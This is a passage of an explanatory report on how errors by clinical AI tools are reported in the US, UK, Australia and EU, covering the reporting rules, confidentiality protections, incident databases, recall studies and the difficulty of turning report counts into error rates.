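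| AI Act, Article 73 (EU) | Developers of high-risk AI, by law | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the incident | The national authority | The Act promises no reply |

### Device reporting in the United States

The federal rule on device reports is 21 CFR Part 803, which FDA's *Medical Device Reporting* (2024) sets out in full. The rule applies to manufacturers, importers and "user facilities," which include hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient surgery centers but not doctors' offices.

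A hospital has to report when it has information that reasonably suggests a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. An injury is serious if it threatens life, causes permanent damage or needs treatment to prevent it. User errors count too, so the hospital still has to report even if the radiologist should have noticed the tool's mistake.

FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* requires a hospital to report a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 work days. The hospital has the same 10 days to report a serious injury, but only to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown. A hospital that has sent any of these reports must also send the FDA an annual summary by January 1, according to the Betsy Lehman Center, a Massachusetts state agency for patient safety.

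The 10-day reporting period begins when medical staff learn enough to suspect the device, which may be days before the safety office reads an incident report. In the invented case of the missed brain bleed, the reviewer needed the vendor's log and readings from three specialists. She rated the tool's effect on care as "possible," and a possible contribution to a serious injury is enough to require a report. The hospital should therefore report to the manufacturer without waiting for the specialists' readings and send those when it has them.

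Manufacturers have wider duties and must report a death, a serious injury or a reportable malfunction within 30 calendar days, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. A malfunction is reportable if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. The deadline is five work days if the company has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm, or if the FDA has asked in writing for faster reports.

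A manufacturer must also fill gaps in the reports it receives by giving the FDA anything it could learn from contacting the hospital or testing the device. Even a short hospital report can therefore start a technical investigation, although the company runs it itself.

Hospitals have no duty to report a malfunction that hurt nobody, but they can report it voluntarily through the FDA's MedWatch program. For example, a hospital might discover that an update has made its image reader less sensitive, and find every affected patient in time to prevent harm. It would not have to tell the FDA. But if it tells the manufacturer, the manufacturer has to decide whether the fault is reportable and, if so, report it to the FDA within 30 days.

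Part 803 gives individual clinicians no separate duty to report, but they and patients may report through MedWatch. A doctor who works at a hospital should also tell the hospital, because its 10-day reporting period can start when she learns of the event.

Under the rule, a report is not necessarily an admission that the device or the hospital caused harm. Federal law also generally keeps a hospital's device report, but not the patient's chart, out of private lawsuits, unless the people who made the report knew that it contained false information.

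### Tools outside FDA control

In 2016 Congress removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device. These include administrative software and much record-keeping software, and vendors usually present AI scribes as record-keeping software. Software that advises clinicians can also be excluded, but only if it doesn't analyze images or signals such as heart tracings and it lets clinicians review the basis for its advice so they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

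The FDA narrowed its oversight of such software in January 2026, when it revised its guidance on clinical decision support. Under the 2022 version, the FDA expected unregulated software to offer a clinician several options. It now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against some software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option makes clinical sense and the software meets the other conditions. Software that reads medical images still counts as a device.

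Whether a tool is a regulated device depends on its features and its maker's claims, not on how much harm an error could do. In the DischargeWriter case, a man's potassium reached a level that could have killed him. If a regulated device had contributed to that, the hospital would have had to tell the manufacturer within 10 work days, and the manufacturer would have had to tell the FDA. If DischargeWriter is not a device, neither the hospital nor the vendor has to tell the FDA anything.

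This gap may soon matter more. On November 13, 2026, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the federal agency that runs Medicare, published a nonbinding plan for clinical AI. According to the National Law Review's *CMS Releases Expansive Clinical Super Intelligence Roadmap*, the agency wants to continue fast-track approval of low-risk decision support and may let FDA requirements override differing state rules. It also stresses monitoring after release. If tools reach patients sooner, more of their faults will be found during use, and nobody has a federal duty to report faults in unregulated tools.

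### The replacement for MAUDE

Since 1999 the FDA has published device reports in a database called MAUDE. Staff who suspect a fault can search it for reports about the same product from other hospitals. The database holds the last ten years of reports, according to the FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, and the agency updates it monthly.

On March 11, 2026, the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single database for all the products it regulates. It planned to move device reports there and retire MAUDE in May, but the move appears to have taken longer. In late July, FDA's *MDR Data Files* still said that MAUDE's data "will become available" in AEMS during 2026, and on August 18 a news service published *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026). It is therefore safer to search both databases for device reports during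 the changeover.

The change does not affect who has to report or when. *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), advice to companies from the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that the FDA has changed some of the codes manufacturers use in electronic reports. If AEMS handles device reports as it handles drug reports, users will be able to search reports back to 1986, compare products and see new reports almost immediately. A hospital could then learn within days that another hospital had reported the same faulty update.

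### What a PSO can keep confidential

Patient safety organizations (PSOs) collect safety reports from many hospitals, look for patterns and send back advice. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects the material hospitals prepare for them, so that staff can write down what went wrong without producing evidence for a lawsuit. In general, a patient's lawyer cannot obtain this material or use it in court, and an employer cannot punish someone for reporting in good faith.

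The protection covers the analysis but not the underlying facts. In the DischargeWriter case, it could cover the quality team's written analysis of why the resident trusted the draft, if the team wrote it for the PSO. The signed summary, the drug chart and the software's log exist for other reasons, so a court can still order the hospital to produce them. Putting copies in the PSO file does not protect the originals.

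Reporting to a patient safety organization (PSO) does not satisfy a duty to report elsewhere. In 2017 Florida's supreme court ruled that incident reports required by state law were not privileged, even though the hospital had placed them in its PSO system. A hospital should therefore write its mandatory reports from ordinary records and keep them separate from its PSO analysis. The privilege has other exceptions, including one for some criminal cases.

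Confidentiality can hinder a repair. The law limits who may receive protected material, and an AI vendor does not automatically qualify. The hospital can instead send the vendor facts from its ordinary records, such as the output, the time and the input. In the DischargeWriter case, those facts would be enough for the vendor to run the test with "hold" and "stop."

Peer review and morbidity conferences usually rely on state-law protection instead. That protection varies by state, and federal courts do not always honor it, whereas the PSO protection applies in both state and federal courts. Hospitals should decide which protection covers an AI review before the first meeting, because they may be unable to add it afterward.

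### State systems and a Medicare incentive

About half of US states require hospitals to report certain serious events. States usually define these events by the harm, such as a death from a medication error, rather than by the product involved. A state duty can therefore apply to an error that began with an AI scribe, even if the FDA rule does not. Pennsylvania, unlike most states, also requires hospitals to report near misses, which gave the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority a large collection of reports to search for AI events in 2025.

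A hospital may have to report the same event to both the state and federal governments. The Betsy Lehman Center warns that a report to the FDA may not meet all other reporting requirements.

Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people, offers clinicians an incentive to report AI events within their own organization. Adding a field for these events to a safety reporting system is an improvement activity that counts toward their 2026 payment scores, according to MDinteractive's *2026 MIPS IA_PSPA_34*. The field must cover near misses as well as harm, and it must include any electronic tool that supports clinical decisions, whether or not the tool is a device. Clinicians must also document how they looked for the cause, but the activity doesn't require them to send reports outside the organization.

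### ECRI's pathway for AI errors

On August 25, 2026, ECRI (2026) opened its Problem Reporting Network to AI errors. The network has taken reports of faulty medical technology since 1972. Clinicians can use it for free without going through their hospital, and they can report a suspected error even if someone caught it before it reached a patient. The tool does not have to be a medical device, so the network is one of the few national places to report a problem with an AI scribe in the US.

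ECRI investigates each report and tells the sender what it found. If it identifies a safety risk, it issues a hazard report to manufacturers, health care providers and regulators. It cannot order a vendor to repair a tool, so its influence depends on customers and regulators acting on its warnings.

ECRI describes the network as confidential, but a promise of confidentiality is not legal privilege. ECRI also runs a PSO with the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, and presents the network as an addition to it. A hospital that wants the protection of the 2005 act should ask which of the two will receive its report.

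The network is too new to judge by results. ECRI justified the expansion partly with a survey of 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not and 35% were unsure. If so many of the people who oversee safety cannot tell whether they have seen a faulty output, an open reporting channel will still miss many failures.

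### The Joint Commission, CHAI and AHRQ

The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) released *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* on September 17, 2025 (ASHE, *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance*). One of its seven elements is voluntary, blinded reporting. A hospital sends a confidential account to an independent organization, which shares the lesson without naming the hospital or the patient. The guidance suggests using patient safety organizations (PSOs) or the Joint Commission's own process for very serious events, and FDA channels if the tool is a regulated device.

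The guidance also mentions CHAI's "upcoming" Health AI Registry as a channel. Accounts of what the two organizations launched in 2026 do not mention the registry. Until CHAI confirms that the registry accepts reports, a hospital should not make it the only outside channel.

The Joint Commission launched a certification, and CHAI released a set of manuals. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* describes the certification as voluntary and open to US hospitals and health systems. The certification covers governance, data management, bias, monitoring and training. Hooper Lundy & Bookman, a health law firm, points out that it does not evaluate individual AI products, so a hospital's certification is not evidence that its sepsis alert works. CHAI's manuals cover eight subjects, including risk assessment and vendor management, but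 reporting events to outsiders is not one of them.

The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), the federal agency that lists PSOs, once planned a larger role. In 2024, it invited PSOs to discuss a safety program for AI in healthcare (*Meeting on the Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Safety Program*). The agenda included recent analyses of AI events from a national safety database.

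Its latest project has a different aim. On October 7, 2026, AHRQ (2026) announced its Super Intelligence for Healthcare Improvement Initiative. "Super intelligence" is the term that a September executive order told federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence." TechTarget's *AHRQ launches $8M health AI competition* describes a contest with $7.95 million in prizes for AI that summarizes medical evidence and for apps that use the agency's data. Some of the apps would help hospitals plan monitoring, but TechTarget's account includes no system for reporting AI errors. The agency may also lack the capacity to build one. By July 2026 it had spent less than $15 million on grants, though Congress had given it $345 million for the year, according to CBS News' *Trump administration has quietly throttled an agency* (2026).

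### The United Kingdom and Australia

In the United Kingdom, clinicians and patients can report a problem with a medical device, including software, through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own centers for device reports from health staff. Manufacturers in Great Britain have had shorter reporting deadlines since June 2025: 2 days for a serious public health threat, 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in a patient's health, and 15 days for other serious incidents.

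England also has Learn from Patient Safety Events, a national NHS service that collects reports of all kinds of incidents. Staff can use it to report an AI error whether or not the tool is a medical device, so it covers unregulated scribes, for which the United States has a reporting gap. But the service is not a device regulator and cannot make a manufacturer act. If a device is involved, staff should also use Yellow Card.

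The gap for scribes is smaller in England. Under NHS England's guidance, a product that uses generative AI to summarize a consultation is likely to count as a medical device, even though the same product could count as ordinary office software in the United States.

In Australia, the company that supplies a device has 48 hours to tell the TGA about a serious threat to public health, 10 days to report a death or serious injury, and 30 days to report an event that could have caused one. A 2023 law extends mandatory reporting to hospitals from March 2026. Clinicians and patients may report directly at any time. These rules would apply to the Australian scribe described at the start, which began recommending treatments, once it became a device. Until then, its errors should be reported through the hospital's or state's incident system.

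### Two sets of rules in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers injuries involving AI devices under a system called vigilance. Manufacturers must report to the national authority within 2, 10 or 15 days, the same deadlines as in Great Britain. Member countries must encourage clinicians and patients to report, and some countries require clinicians to do so.

Article 73 of the AI Act separately requires developers to report serious incidents involving AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. They have 15 days to report, or 10 if someone died. The limit is 2 days for a widespread breach of the law or serious disruption of essential services such as power. A hospital that identifies a serious incident must tell the developer immediately and then the authorities.

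For medical devices, Article 73 applies only to breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, because the vigilance rules already cover injuries. If an AI device misses a skin cancer, the manufacturer reports the injury under those rules. Article 73 could require another report, to a different authority, if the device works so much worse on dark skin that its use amounts to unlawful discrimination.

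This duty has little practical effect yet, because a 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from December 2, 2027, to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as ranking emergency patients by urgency, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices. A scribe that only writes notes will probably be neither a device nor high-risk, so an error in its notes would trigger neither duty.

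### Voluntary and confidential, or mandatory and public

The Joint Commission and CHAI argue that voluntary, confidential reporting lets hospitals learn from one another without a "stifling regulatory burden" that could hold back useful tools. Another argument for confidentiality is that a doctor who knows a patient's lawyer might read her report will write less, and may leave out details investigators need, such as the fact that she signed the note after nine seconds. The usual precedent is aviation, where pilots report their own mistakes confidentially to a NASA program.

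Critics can reply that hospitals have had confidential channels for years and most events still go unreported. Protection from lawsuits removes only one reason for not reporting, and ECRI also blames complicated reporting systems, according to TechTarget (2026). A voluntary system also gets most of its reports from hospitals that already take safety seriously. The Joint Commission and CHAI, which wrote the guidance, both have a stake in the question, since the Joint Commission sells accreditation to hospitals and CHAI's members include companies that make AI.

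The case for mandatory public reporting is that it does not depend on goodwill and lets patients, researchers and other hospitals see the results. But a legal duty does not guarantee useful reports. HealthDay's *Medical Device Adverse Event Reports Often Incomplete, Inaccurate* (2026) describes a study in *The BMJ* of 6,308 summary reports, in which manufacturers had grouped 159,503 events. Of these summaries, 55% missed the 30-day deadline and 57% identified no problem with the device or its use. Mistakes on the forms hid 11,902 events. In *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (2026), Kenner reports that the researchers said the FDA had let some companies send such information.

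These reports covered devices in general, and 91% of the events involved the highest-risk class, so reports about AI may be better or worse. The study does show that a duty to report needs enforcement. It also supports making reports public, since the researchers could find the late and empty ones only because the database was open. Nobody outside a PSO could check its records this way.

Manufacturers can fairly object to publication because, as Morgan Lewis warns, outsiders may misread reports that contain unverified claims, especially as AEMS makes products easy to compare. Withholding the reports would prevent this, but it would also hide real differences between products. Vendors should publish how often people use each tool, because a count of reports means little without the number of uses.

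Whether a hospital has to report and who may read the report are separate choices, though people in this dispute treat them as one. Pennsylvania requires hospitals to report but keeps individual reports confidential, while the FDA accepts voluntary reports and publishes them without the reporter's name.

Hospitals should have to report every death and serious injury. These are few enough to make that practical, and serious enough that the public should see a version of each report without names. Near misses are far more common, and reporting them depends on people admitting mistakes that nobody else noticed, so voluntary, confidential reporting suits them better. The FDA's rule for hospitals already follows roughly this pattern for devices. Extending it to all clinical AI would mean basing the duty to report on the harm to the patient instead of the software's legal status.

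The main objection to a duty to report is that hospitals often cannot tell whether an unregulated tool contributed to harm. The duty might produce thousands of speculative reports, or discourage hospitals from investigating closely. Speculative reports are tolerable, because hospitals already apply the "may have contributed" standard to scanners and pumps. The second risk is harder to address, because a hospital that never checks whether an AI scribe wrote the wrong dose will have nothing to report. The duty would therefore work only if hospitals also had to label AI outputs and keep the records.

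## What the incident databases show

Researchers searching incident databases have found injuries, malfunctions and recalls involving clinical AI tools, but nobody has been able to calculate a failure rate from these findings. The databases rarely record how often clinicians used each tool, and they cannot show how many errors went unreported.

### FDA reports on AI devices

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports in the FDA's MAUDE database from 2010 through 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices.

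Two products account for 594 of the reports, or 63%. One is a laboratory system that identifies bacteria and other microbes, and most reports about it describe a wrong identification. The other is a blood glucose monitor sold directly to consumers, and its users mainly reported incorrect readings. These products may have more users than the others, or manufacturers that report more carefully, so the numbers do not show that either product is unusually bad.

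A few products account for most of the 943 reports on AI devices, so the data are of little use for judging the hundreds of image readers on the market. Babic and colleagues state that fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of these reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. But in their own table, the four product types with the most reports account for 776, or 82%, and four devices could not have produced more than that. The claim that AI reports are unusually concentrated is therefore doubtful.

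About 91% of the reports were classed as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and two as deaths. Both deaths involved people who used the glucose monitor, but the reports described the deaths as unrelated to it. One injury report concerned a heart test that wrongly gave a negative result, which the company's investigation traced to an analyst's mistake, not the software. The database's death and injury counts therefore include harm that a device may not have caused.

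Many reports also lack basic facts.

| Missing information | Reports on AI devices | Reports on devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| When it happened | 32% | 22% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The lack of a location is a particular problem for AI because a tool can work well at one hospital and badly at another. Manufacturers cannot always supply the missing information. In one case, the glucose monitor's manufacturer wrote that the user had refused to help it look for the fault.

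### Separating AI faults from other faults

A report about an AI device may have nothing to do with its AI. For example, a scanner counts as an AI device if its software marks tumors, even when the reported problem is a broken cable.

Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, reviewed 429 reports to see whether they could tell which were related to AI. They judged 108 (25%) to be potentially related and 173 (40%) unlikely to be. The other 148 (35%) contained too little information to decide, so the share potentially related to AI could be from 25% to 60%.

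An earlier study sorted 266 reports by where the problem arose. According to Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns*, 82% involved difficulty acquiring the data that the AI needed, and 11% involved the device itself, including its algorithms. Of all the reports, 16% described harm to a patient, 66% a hazard and 4% a near miss. Problems with how people used the devices were more common among the harmful events than among the others. A hospital that tests only a tool's algorithm could therefore miss most of the problems that people report.

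The total number of reports found depends on how researchers search. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports 489 adverse events, including one death, for 36 of 691 devices. Some of the 655 devices with no reported events may be very safe, but others may have few users, or users who do not report problems.

Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) gives a higher total because it covers later years and a longer list of devices. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports filed between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of 1,357 AI devices. At least 115 of the reports, or 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming.

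Manufacturers and the people who report problems can also disagree about what happened. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic heart monitors had failed to recognize abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that its device had missed only one abnormal event, and that some of the other incidents came from problems with displaying data, not from the AI. This distinction helps engineers repair the monitor, but a display fault can also keep a doctor from seeing an abnormal rhythm.

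### A surgical device before and after AI

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. It had been on the market for about three years when its maker added AI in 2021. By then, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. The agency has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, including reports of injuries to at least 10 people between late 2021 and November 2025.

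Most of the injury reports allege that the system gave surgeons wrong information about where their instruments were. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued, claiming that the AI contributed. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the system, told Reuters that no credible evidence connects the system or its AI with any injury. Reuters could not verify the claims in the lawsuits.

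Reports rose from fewer than three a year (eight in three years) to about 25 a year (100 in about four years). This ninefold increase is a good reason to investigate, but it does not establish that the AI caused any of the injuries, or even that operations became more dangerous.

Reports may have increased because surgeons used the system more often. If they had used it in 4,000 operations before the change and 50,000 afterward (both figures are invented), there would have been two reports per 1,000 operations in each period. Publicity about injuries may also have prompted more people to report, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports of the same incident. The manufacturer may have changed other parts of the system too.

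An investigator would need to know the number of operations in each period, the software version and whether the surgeon was using the AI feature. The AI identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates a path between two points the surgeon chooses, so it might have played no part if a loose sensor made an instrument appear in the wrong place.

A fairer comparison would use hospitals that received the AI at different times. If injuries per operation rose at each hospital soon after it installed the AI, but not at hospitals still using the old version, changes in publicity or reporting habits would be less likely to explain the rise. The lawsuits may also produce evidence that the database lacks, although a court order currently keeps some of it confidential.

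### Recalls and software versions

Recalls are stronger evidence of a fault than single reports because someone has decided that the product needs correction. A software recall may involve a repair or new instructions rather than removal from use.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices that the FDA had authorized by August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), half within 458 days of authorization. They also searched MAUDE and manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries.

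| Where the researchers found a problem | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| FDA reports and European notices | 16 | 8 |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 |
| FDA reports only | 36 | 6 |
| Neither | 826 | 22 |

Manufacturers recalled 14 of the 52 devices with an FDA report (27%), compared with 29 of the 851 without one (3%). This suggests that reports help identify faulty products, although some people may have reported a problem only after hearing of the recall.

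Twenty-two of the 43 recalled devices appeared in neither source. Their manufacturers may have found the faults through their own tests or customer complaints. The researchers matched records by product and company name, so they may also have missed some reports. Either way, a hospital that finds no reports about a tool should not conclude that the tool has no known faults.

The most commonly cited problems were with how people used the device (12 of the recalled devices), followed by problems with the software (11) and the output (10). Devices that combined software with hardware were recalled more often than software sold alone (12% versus 2%), so some recalls may have had nothing to do with AI.

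Ren and colleagues also conclude that devices were more likely to be recalled if information about their clinical testing was missing, but their evidence is weak. They estimated that missing information raised the risk of recall at any given time by 39%, with a plausible range from 16% lower to about three and a half times as high.

A 2025 study linked 60 of 950 AI-enabled medical devices to 182 recalls, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors, according to the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization. That could mean devices reach the market with too little testing, or that manufacturers watch new products most closely. The federal health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

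A product's total can also hide a fault in one version. The 2026 analysis of radiology AI devices mentioned earlier found that 44.9% had gone through version updates, and it connected some adverse events and recalls with software defects. But Sebin and Karaman Sebin, who summarize the analysis, note that records of updates are incompletely linked to records of later events.

In a hypothetical example, an image reader has 10 reports in 10,000 uses, or 0.1%. Two reports came from 9,000 uses of the old version and eight from 1,000 uses of the new one, so the rate rose from 0.02% to 0.8%. Nobody could see this rise from reports that name only the product and not the version.

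### Pennsylvania's reports and ECRI's survey

Unlike MAUDE, Pennsylvania's database also covers events that involve unregulated software, such as most US AI scribes. The Patient Safety Authority searched it for reports involving AI in 2025 and examined a limited sample.

In most of these reports, AI had caught a problem or was meant to prevent one. Several described an image tool finding something a person had missed. Others involved systems that predict when a patient is about to get out of bed, but staff often could not reach the patient before a fall. AI had caused or contributed to the event in only a few reports.

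This result is encouraging, but it does not show that AI prevents more harm than it causes. Staff can report a fracture that a radiologist missed and a tool flagged, but a fracture that both missed may go unnoticed. The database will therefore tend to include a larger share of AI's successes than of the errors that clinicians accepted.

Clinicians may not report the errors they catch, either. In the Betsy Lehman Center's *Rebecca Jones on recent trends in patient safety data*, the Authority's research director asks whether a clinician disregarding unsuitable advice from an AI tool counts as an event. She suggests many clinicians may see this as an expected part of working with AI.

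In the 2026 ECRI survey, 31% of the 124 respondents had seen an output they believed was wrong or misleading, and 35% were unsure. Only 9%, or about 11 people, reported an error that had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

These are percentages of people, not of outputs, so a manager who heard about one bad output in a year counts the same as one who saw a hundred. Two respondents from the same hospital may also have described the same error, and leaders may know less about daily errors than the staff who use the tools. Still, the survey suggests that such errors reach patients. Respondents encountered ambient scribes more often than any other AI tool (37%), and these scribes are largely absent from the FDA's data.

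### Why a count is not a rate

In this invented example, tool A has five times as many reports as tool B but a much lower rate of reports.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 10 | 2 |
| Uses | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Reports per million uses | 10 | 200 |

Tool B looks 20 times worse. Its rate is imprecise because it rests on only two reports, but it is probably higher than tool A's, even allowing for chance. If the same share of errors was reported for both tools, a buyer who looked only at the number of reports would choose the wrong one.

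The share of errors that staff report can vary greatly. If Tool A is a risk alert whose errors staff usually dismiss without comment, they might report only 1% of them. If Tool B is new and its project team asks about problems every day, staff might report half.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 10 | 2 |
| Share of errors reported | 1% | 50% |
| Actual errors | 1,000 | 4 |
| Errors per million uses | 1,000 | 400 |

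After this correction, tool A has two and a half times the error rate of tool B. The buyer would have been right to choose the tool with fewer reports, but only by luck. Nobody can make this correction from a database, because it doesn't include unreported errors. A hospital can estimate the missing share only by reviewing a sample of cases and checking how many of the errors it finds were reported.

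The reasons incidents go unreported can also differ between tools and hospitals. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, the plan for a systematic review, lists a general culture of not reporting as one of these reasons.

Pennsylvania's reports as a whole can be compared with the amount of care provided. In *Patient Safety in Acute and Ambulatory Care in 2025*, Kepner and Jones (2026) counted 326,672 reports, 3.6% more than in 2024, but the preliminary rate for hospitals fell by 0.5, to 32.0 reports per 1,000 patient days. The count may have risen while the rate fell partly because the count is based on when reports were filed and the rate on when events occurred. Kepner and Jones caution that such changes may reflect differences in reporting rather than in safety.

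The state cannot calculate a rate of AI errors from patient days, because one day in the hospital may involve twenty AI outputs and another none. It would need each hospital to count how often it used each tool.

### The dispute over event reports

Babic and colleagues argue that a reporting system built around single events is poorly suited to AI. Their example is a tool that gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the tool may still be working properly, since it also gave a 20% chance of that result. But if it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is wrong with the tool, and no report about a single patient could show it.

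Drift is hard to see for the same reason. Suppose a tool should find 200 cancers a year and misses 5% of them, or 10. Drift then raises the miss rate to 8%, or 16 cancers. If staff report a third of the misses, reports rise from about three a year to about five. Each report describes an ordinary missed cancer, and the increase would not stand out. Bias against a group of patients is even harder to detect if reports omit the patient's group.

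The European Society of Radiology's recommendations, *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations*, list declining performance and worse results in some patient groups among the problems manufacturers need to look for after launch. European law already requires manufacturers to actively collect performance data instead of waiting for complaints.

Event reports can reveal failures that a monitoring team hasn't thought to measure. Babic and colleagues describe two reports about a platform that lets staff follow patients' heart monitors remotely. In both cases, the platform failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. A team that checked only whether the alerts were accurate could have missed this fault. The two reports identified a potentially fatal problem, although nobody could calculate from them how often it occurs.

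Reports can also lead researchers to questions no one has asked. Jones told the Betsy Lehman Center that her team found a danger in Pennsylvania's reports that no earlier research had identified. Falls around the time patients left the hospital were more than two and a half times as likely to cause serious injury as other falls. The finding was not about AI, but it shows that researchers can find patterns by combining reports about single events. Jones's team needed reports of harmless falls as well as harmful ones to make the comparison.

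Babic and colleagues are right about drift and bias, and a hospital that relies on reports alone will probably miss both. This is a reason to add monitoring while continuing to collect reports. Several of their other criticisms are about how people fill in MAUDE rather than event reporting itself. For example, 90% of reports on devices in general omit the location, which a better form could fix.

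The two methods also work best together. If a nurse reports that a sepsis alert seems to miss patients on dialysis, one case cannot prove her right, but her report gives the quality program a group to check that it might otherwise have overlooked. Likewise, a monitoring team that finds a rise in errors can search the reports for an explanation, such as a new scanner or a confusing screen.

### Babic and colleagues' proposed reforms

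Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers send the FDA regular updates as well as reports of individual events. Every three months, a manufacturer would disclose any substantial change in its tool's training data or conditions of use. The FDA would recommend performance measures after consulting the industry.

The updates would address two causes of declining accuracy. In concept drift, the relationship between patients' characteristics and the outcome changes. This could happen if a hospital used a tool designed for general admissions to manage the queue for intensive care. In covariate shift, the relationship stays the same but the mix of patients changes, as when a tool trained on obese younger men is used on older men who are not obese.

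Manufacturers would also check algorithmic stability, meaning that a tool gives similar outputs for medically similar patients. A skin cancer tool might rely on the contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin, and so raise more false alarms in paler patients. A tester could check for this by comparing the tool's outputs for pairs of patients who differ in skin tone but not in any medically relevant way.

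The researchers want better checks for missing information and wrong classifications in the existing database. They also suggest an independent investigation of deaths and serious injuries before anyone files a report. This would make the classifications more reliable, but it could delay a warning to other hospitals by weeks. It would be safer to file the report on time and correct it when the investigation ends.

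A larger change would be to give each tool a label, like the nutrition label on food, describing the patients on whom the developer trained and tested it. If those patients were white men aged 35 to 49 in New York, a clinic treating young Black women in California would know to be cautious. The label would warn the clinic that drift is possible, but the clinic couldn't use it to tell whether drift had occurred.

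The quarterly updates have a similar limit because, as Babic and colleagues acknowledge, manufacturers can report only the changes they know about. Hospitals will often be the first to know that their patients or equipment have changed, so manufacturers would need to get that information from them. Manufacturers could also use the updates to publish how many times people had used each version. Researchers could then calculate reports per million uses for each version, but they would still need sample audits to estimate how many errors went unreported.
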